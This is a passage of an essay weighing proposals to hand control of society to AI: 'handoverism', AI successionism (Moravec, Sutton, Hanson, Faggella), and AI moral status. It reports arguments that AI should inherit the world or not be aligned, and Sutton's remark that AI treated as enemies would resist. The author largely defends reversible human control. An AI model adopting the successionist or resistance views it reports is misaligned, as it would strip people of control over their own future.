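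Klein considers human control inseparable from human understanding. His father, a retired mathematician, spent his career around two problems that he thought nobody had any idea how to solve, and OpenAI's systems solved both in an afternoon. Klein imagines this happening for years, with each generation of AI building on the last one's proofs, until people depend on a science that nobody understands.

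Fondacaro (2026) reports in *Would I Press the AI Button?* that Klein also draws on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama to argue that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity. Klein concludes that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity."

Fondacaro thinks this describes the loss as people at the top of society would see it. Most people already live with science they can't follow and with decisions made by strangers. They control hospital scanners through regulation, licensing and liability, without understanding the physics. In his view, people's sense of autonomy depends much more on having a real say at work, in health care and in public institutions. He also thinks people can learn from AI, and cites a study of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go, which found that their decisions improved significantly after AI surpassed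 them.

Fondacaro is right that people can control things most of them don't understand. But someone at the scanner regulator understands scanners and would notice if a manufacturer's safety claims made no sense. If AI systems did that job too, the regulator would still exist, but people might have no way of telling whether it worked. The Go study is encouraging about human understanding but less relevant to human control, since players can learn a lot from a program that still beats them every time.

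The most important feature of Klein's bargain may be its permanence. If Americans could press the button again after ten years and undo everything, many who would refuse his offer might accept this reversible one. Klein expects competition to bring about the handover in small steps rather than through such a clear choice, so people could end up with the bargain without having accepted it.

### Handing over decisions on purpose

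People often use their control to let someone else decide. Patients rely on surgeons, and many elected governments leave interest rates to an independent central bank. A town could let an AI system run its buses and vote every four years on whether to continue. If residents understood the arrangement and could take over the buses within weeks, they would decide less often but still have effective control. But the town, like the hospitals with their scheduling system, would have to keep paying for people who could do the work themselves.

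Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, describes "handoverism", an idea discussed in Silicon Valley that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI gently and by choice. He lists five versions, including "Night Watchman", "President Claude" and "God". These arrangements could differ enormously. An AI that only prevented violence would leave people to decide about schools and taxes, and voters could replace an AI president if the office had a fixed term. People would have neither power under an AI that decided everything forever.

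It is unclear how many people hold this view. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a big AI laboratory who expects an AI to rule everyone and hopes it will be benevolent. This isn't his preference, but he thinks nobody can stop superintelligence and is more afraid that everyone will die. Teslo says many people in San Francisco see such rule as one of the better outcomes, though she had lived there for only three weeks. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, reports something similar and calls it the "Silent Consensus", according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. But Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

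The employee's preference would be reasonable if death and benevolent AI rule were the only options. But his argument depends on the premise that nobody can stop superintelligence, which he is helping to build. If governments could delay it or limit its powers, people would have better options.

The handover would also need people's consent, and hardly anyone has been asked. Even a worldwide vote would lack the consent of those who voted against it and everyone not yet born. We accept this for ordinary laws partly because the losers can campaign to change them and later generations can repeal them. Neither group could undo a permanent handover. So a large majority in favour today would be a much better reason to try AI rule for ten years than to make it irreversible.

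### The case for AI successors

Some people would go further and let AI replace humanity. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of AI successionists as people who consider AI "our rightful heir". They think it is wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values, and would hand over the world even if people went extinct. Torres points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject this view but still want a new species to replace ours, and hope to join it by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Whether that would leave people in power depends on whether an uploaded person is still the same person.

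The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known case for machine successors in *Mind Children* (1988). He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would work for people for a while and then seek their own fortunes, as children do. People, their "aged parents", would "silently fade away". Moravec thought little need be lost, because the machines would carry human culture forward.

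Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, also compares AI systems to children. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he says people should guide and teach AI systems instead of treating them as tools or slaves, and that the systems will eventually become independent. He warns that systems treated as enemies would have every reason to resist.

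Sutton has argued elsewhere that succession is inevitable. He reasons that nobody governs the world as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will eventually gain the most resources and power. The first premise could stop being true if countries agreed on limits, and the last is doubtful, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Even if he is right that succession is inevitable, it might not be good.

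The economist Robin Hanson argues that people would lose control of the future even without AI. Each generation departs from its ancestors' values and eventually takes their place, and our descendants may become as strange to us as any machine. He therefore thinks much fear of AI is really fear of change. This is a useful challenge to anyone who objects to AI successors only because their values would differ from ours. But AI successors wouldn't have basic human needs such as food, air and company. Sharing those needs has so far limited how far each generation's interests could diverge from its parents'.

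*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) describes the writer Dan Faggella's belief that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro rejects the conclusion but takes the reasoning seriously. He accepts Tegmark's description of machines as a more adaptable form of life, which can redesign its hardware as well as its behaviour, and sees no scientific reason why people must always be superior. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish a duty to step aside, because being cleverer and stronger than others doesn't entitle anyone to take what is theirs.

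The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks. Parents usually choose to have children, whereas a few companies would create these successors on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it. Parents can also be almost certain that their children have experiences, and we don't have that certainty about AI systems.

### If nobody is there to enjoy it

Nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences. If they can't, a civilisation of AI successors could fill the galaxy with factories and mathematics without anyone enjoying any of it. Bostrom compares this to a Disneyland with no children. It would be a catastrophe by nearly any standard, including that of most successionists.

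A successionist could accept the uncertainty and still want to take the gamble. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and a future of successors is worth 10 if they have experiences and 0 if they don't. With a 20 percent chance that they do, replacing people is worth 2 on average, twice as much as keeping them. But this calculation leaves out the option of having both. If people and AI systems could live alongside one another, the average would be 3. Replacing people would be better only if people used a great deal of space or resources that the successors could use instead. The successors might also be miserable, in which case creating more of them would make things worse.

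Ball defends human control without denying that AI might matter morally. He told an audience at Harvard that people's history of building civilisation entitles them to go on running it, and that AI systems may join the conversation as long as it remains a human one. The Harvard Salient, a student publication, objects that he didn't explain what makes human rule valuable. It also objects to his remedy, which would restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. The second objection is serious, because the remedy could give a few people enormous power. On the first, people alive today inherited most of civilisation rather than building it, so a better reason for human rule may be that eight billion of them live here and will bear the consequences of whatever anyone decides.

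If AI systems did have experiences, people would have duties to them, such as not making them suffer for convenience. The systems might also have a claim to some legal rights, though that wouldn't automatically entitle them to govern, just as tourists have full moral standing but can't vote. Excluding AI systems from government forever would be much harder to justify if billions of them lived under laws they had no part in making. People who were still in charge a century from now could share power with AI systems once there was good evidence that they had experiences, but people who had already given up power could do nothing if they learned that the systems felt nothing.
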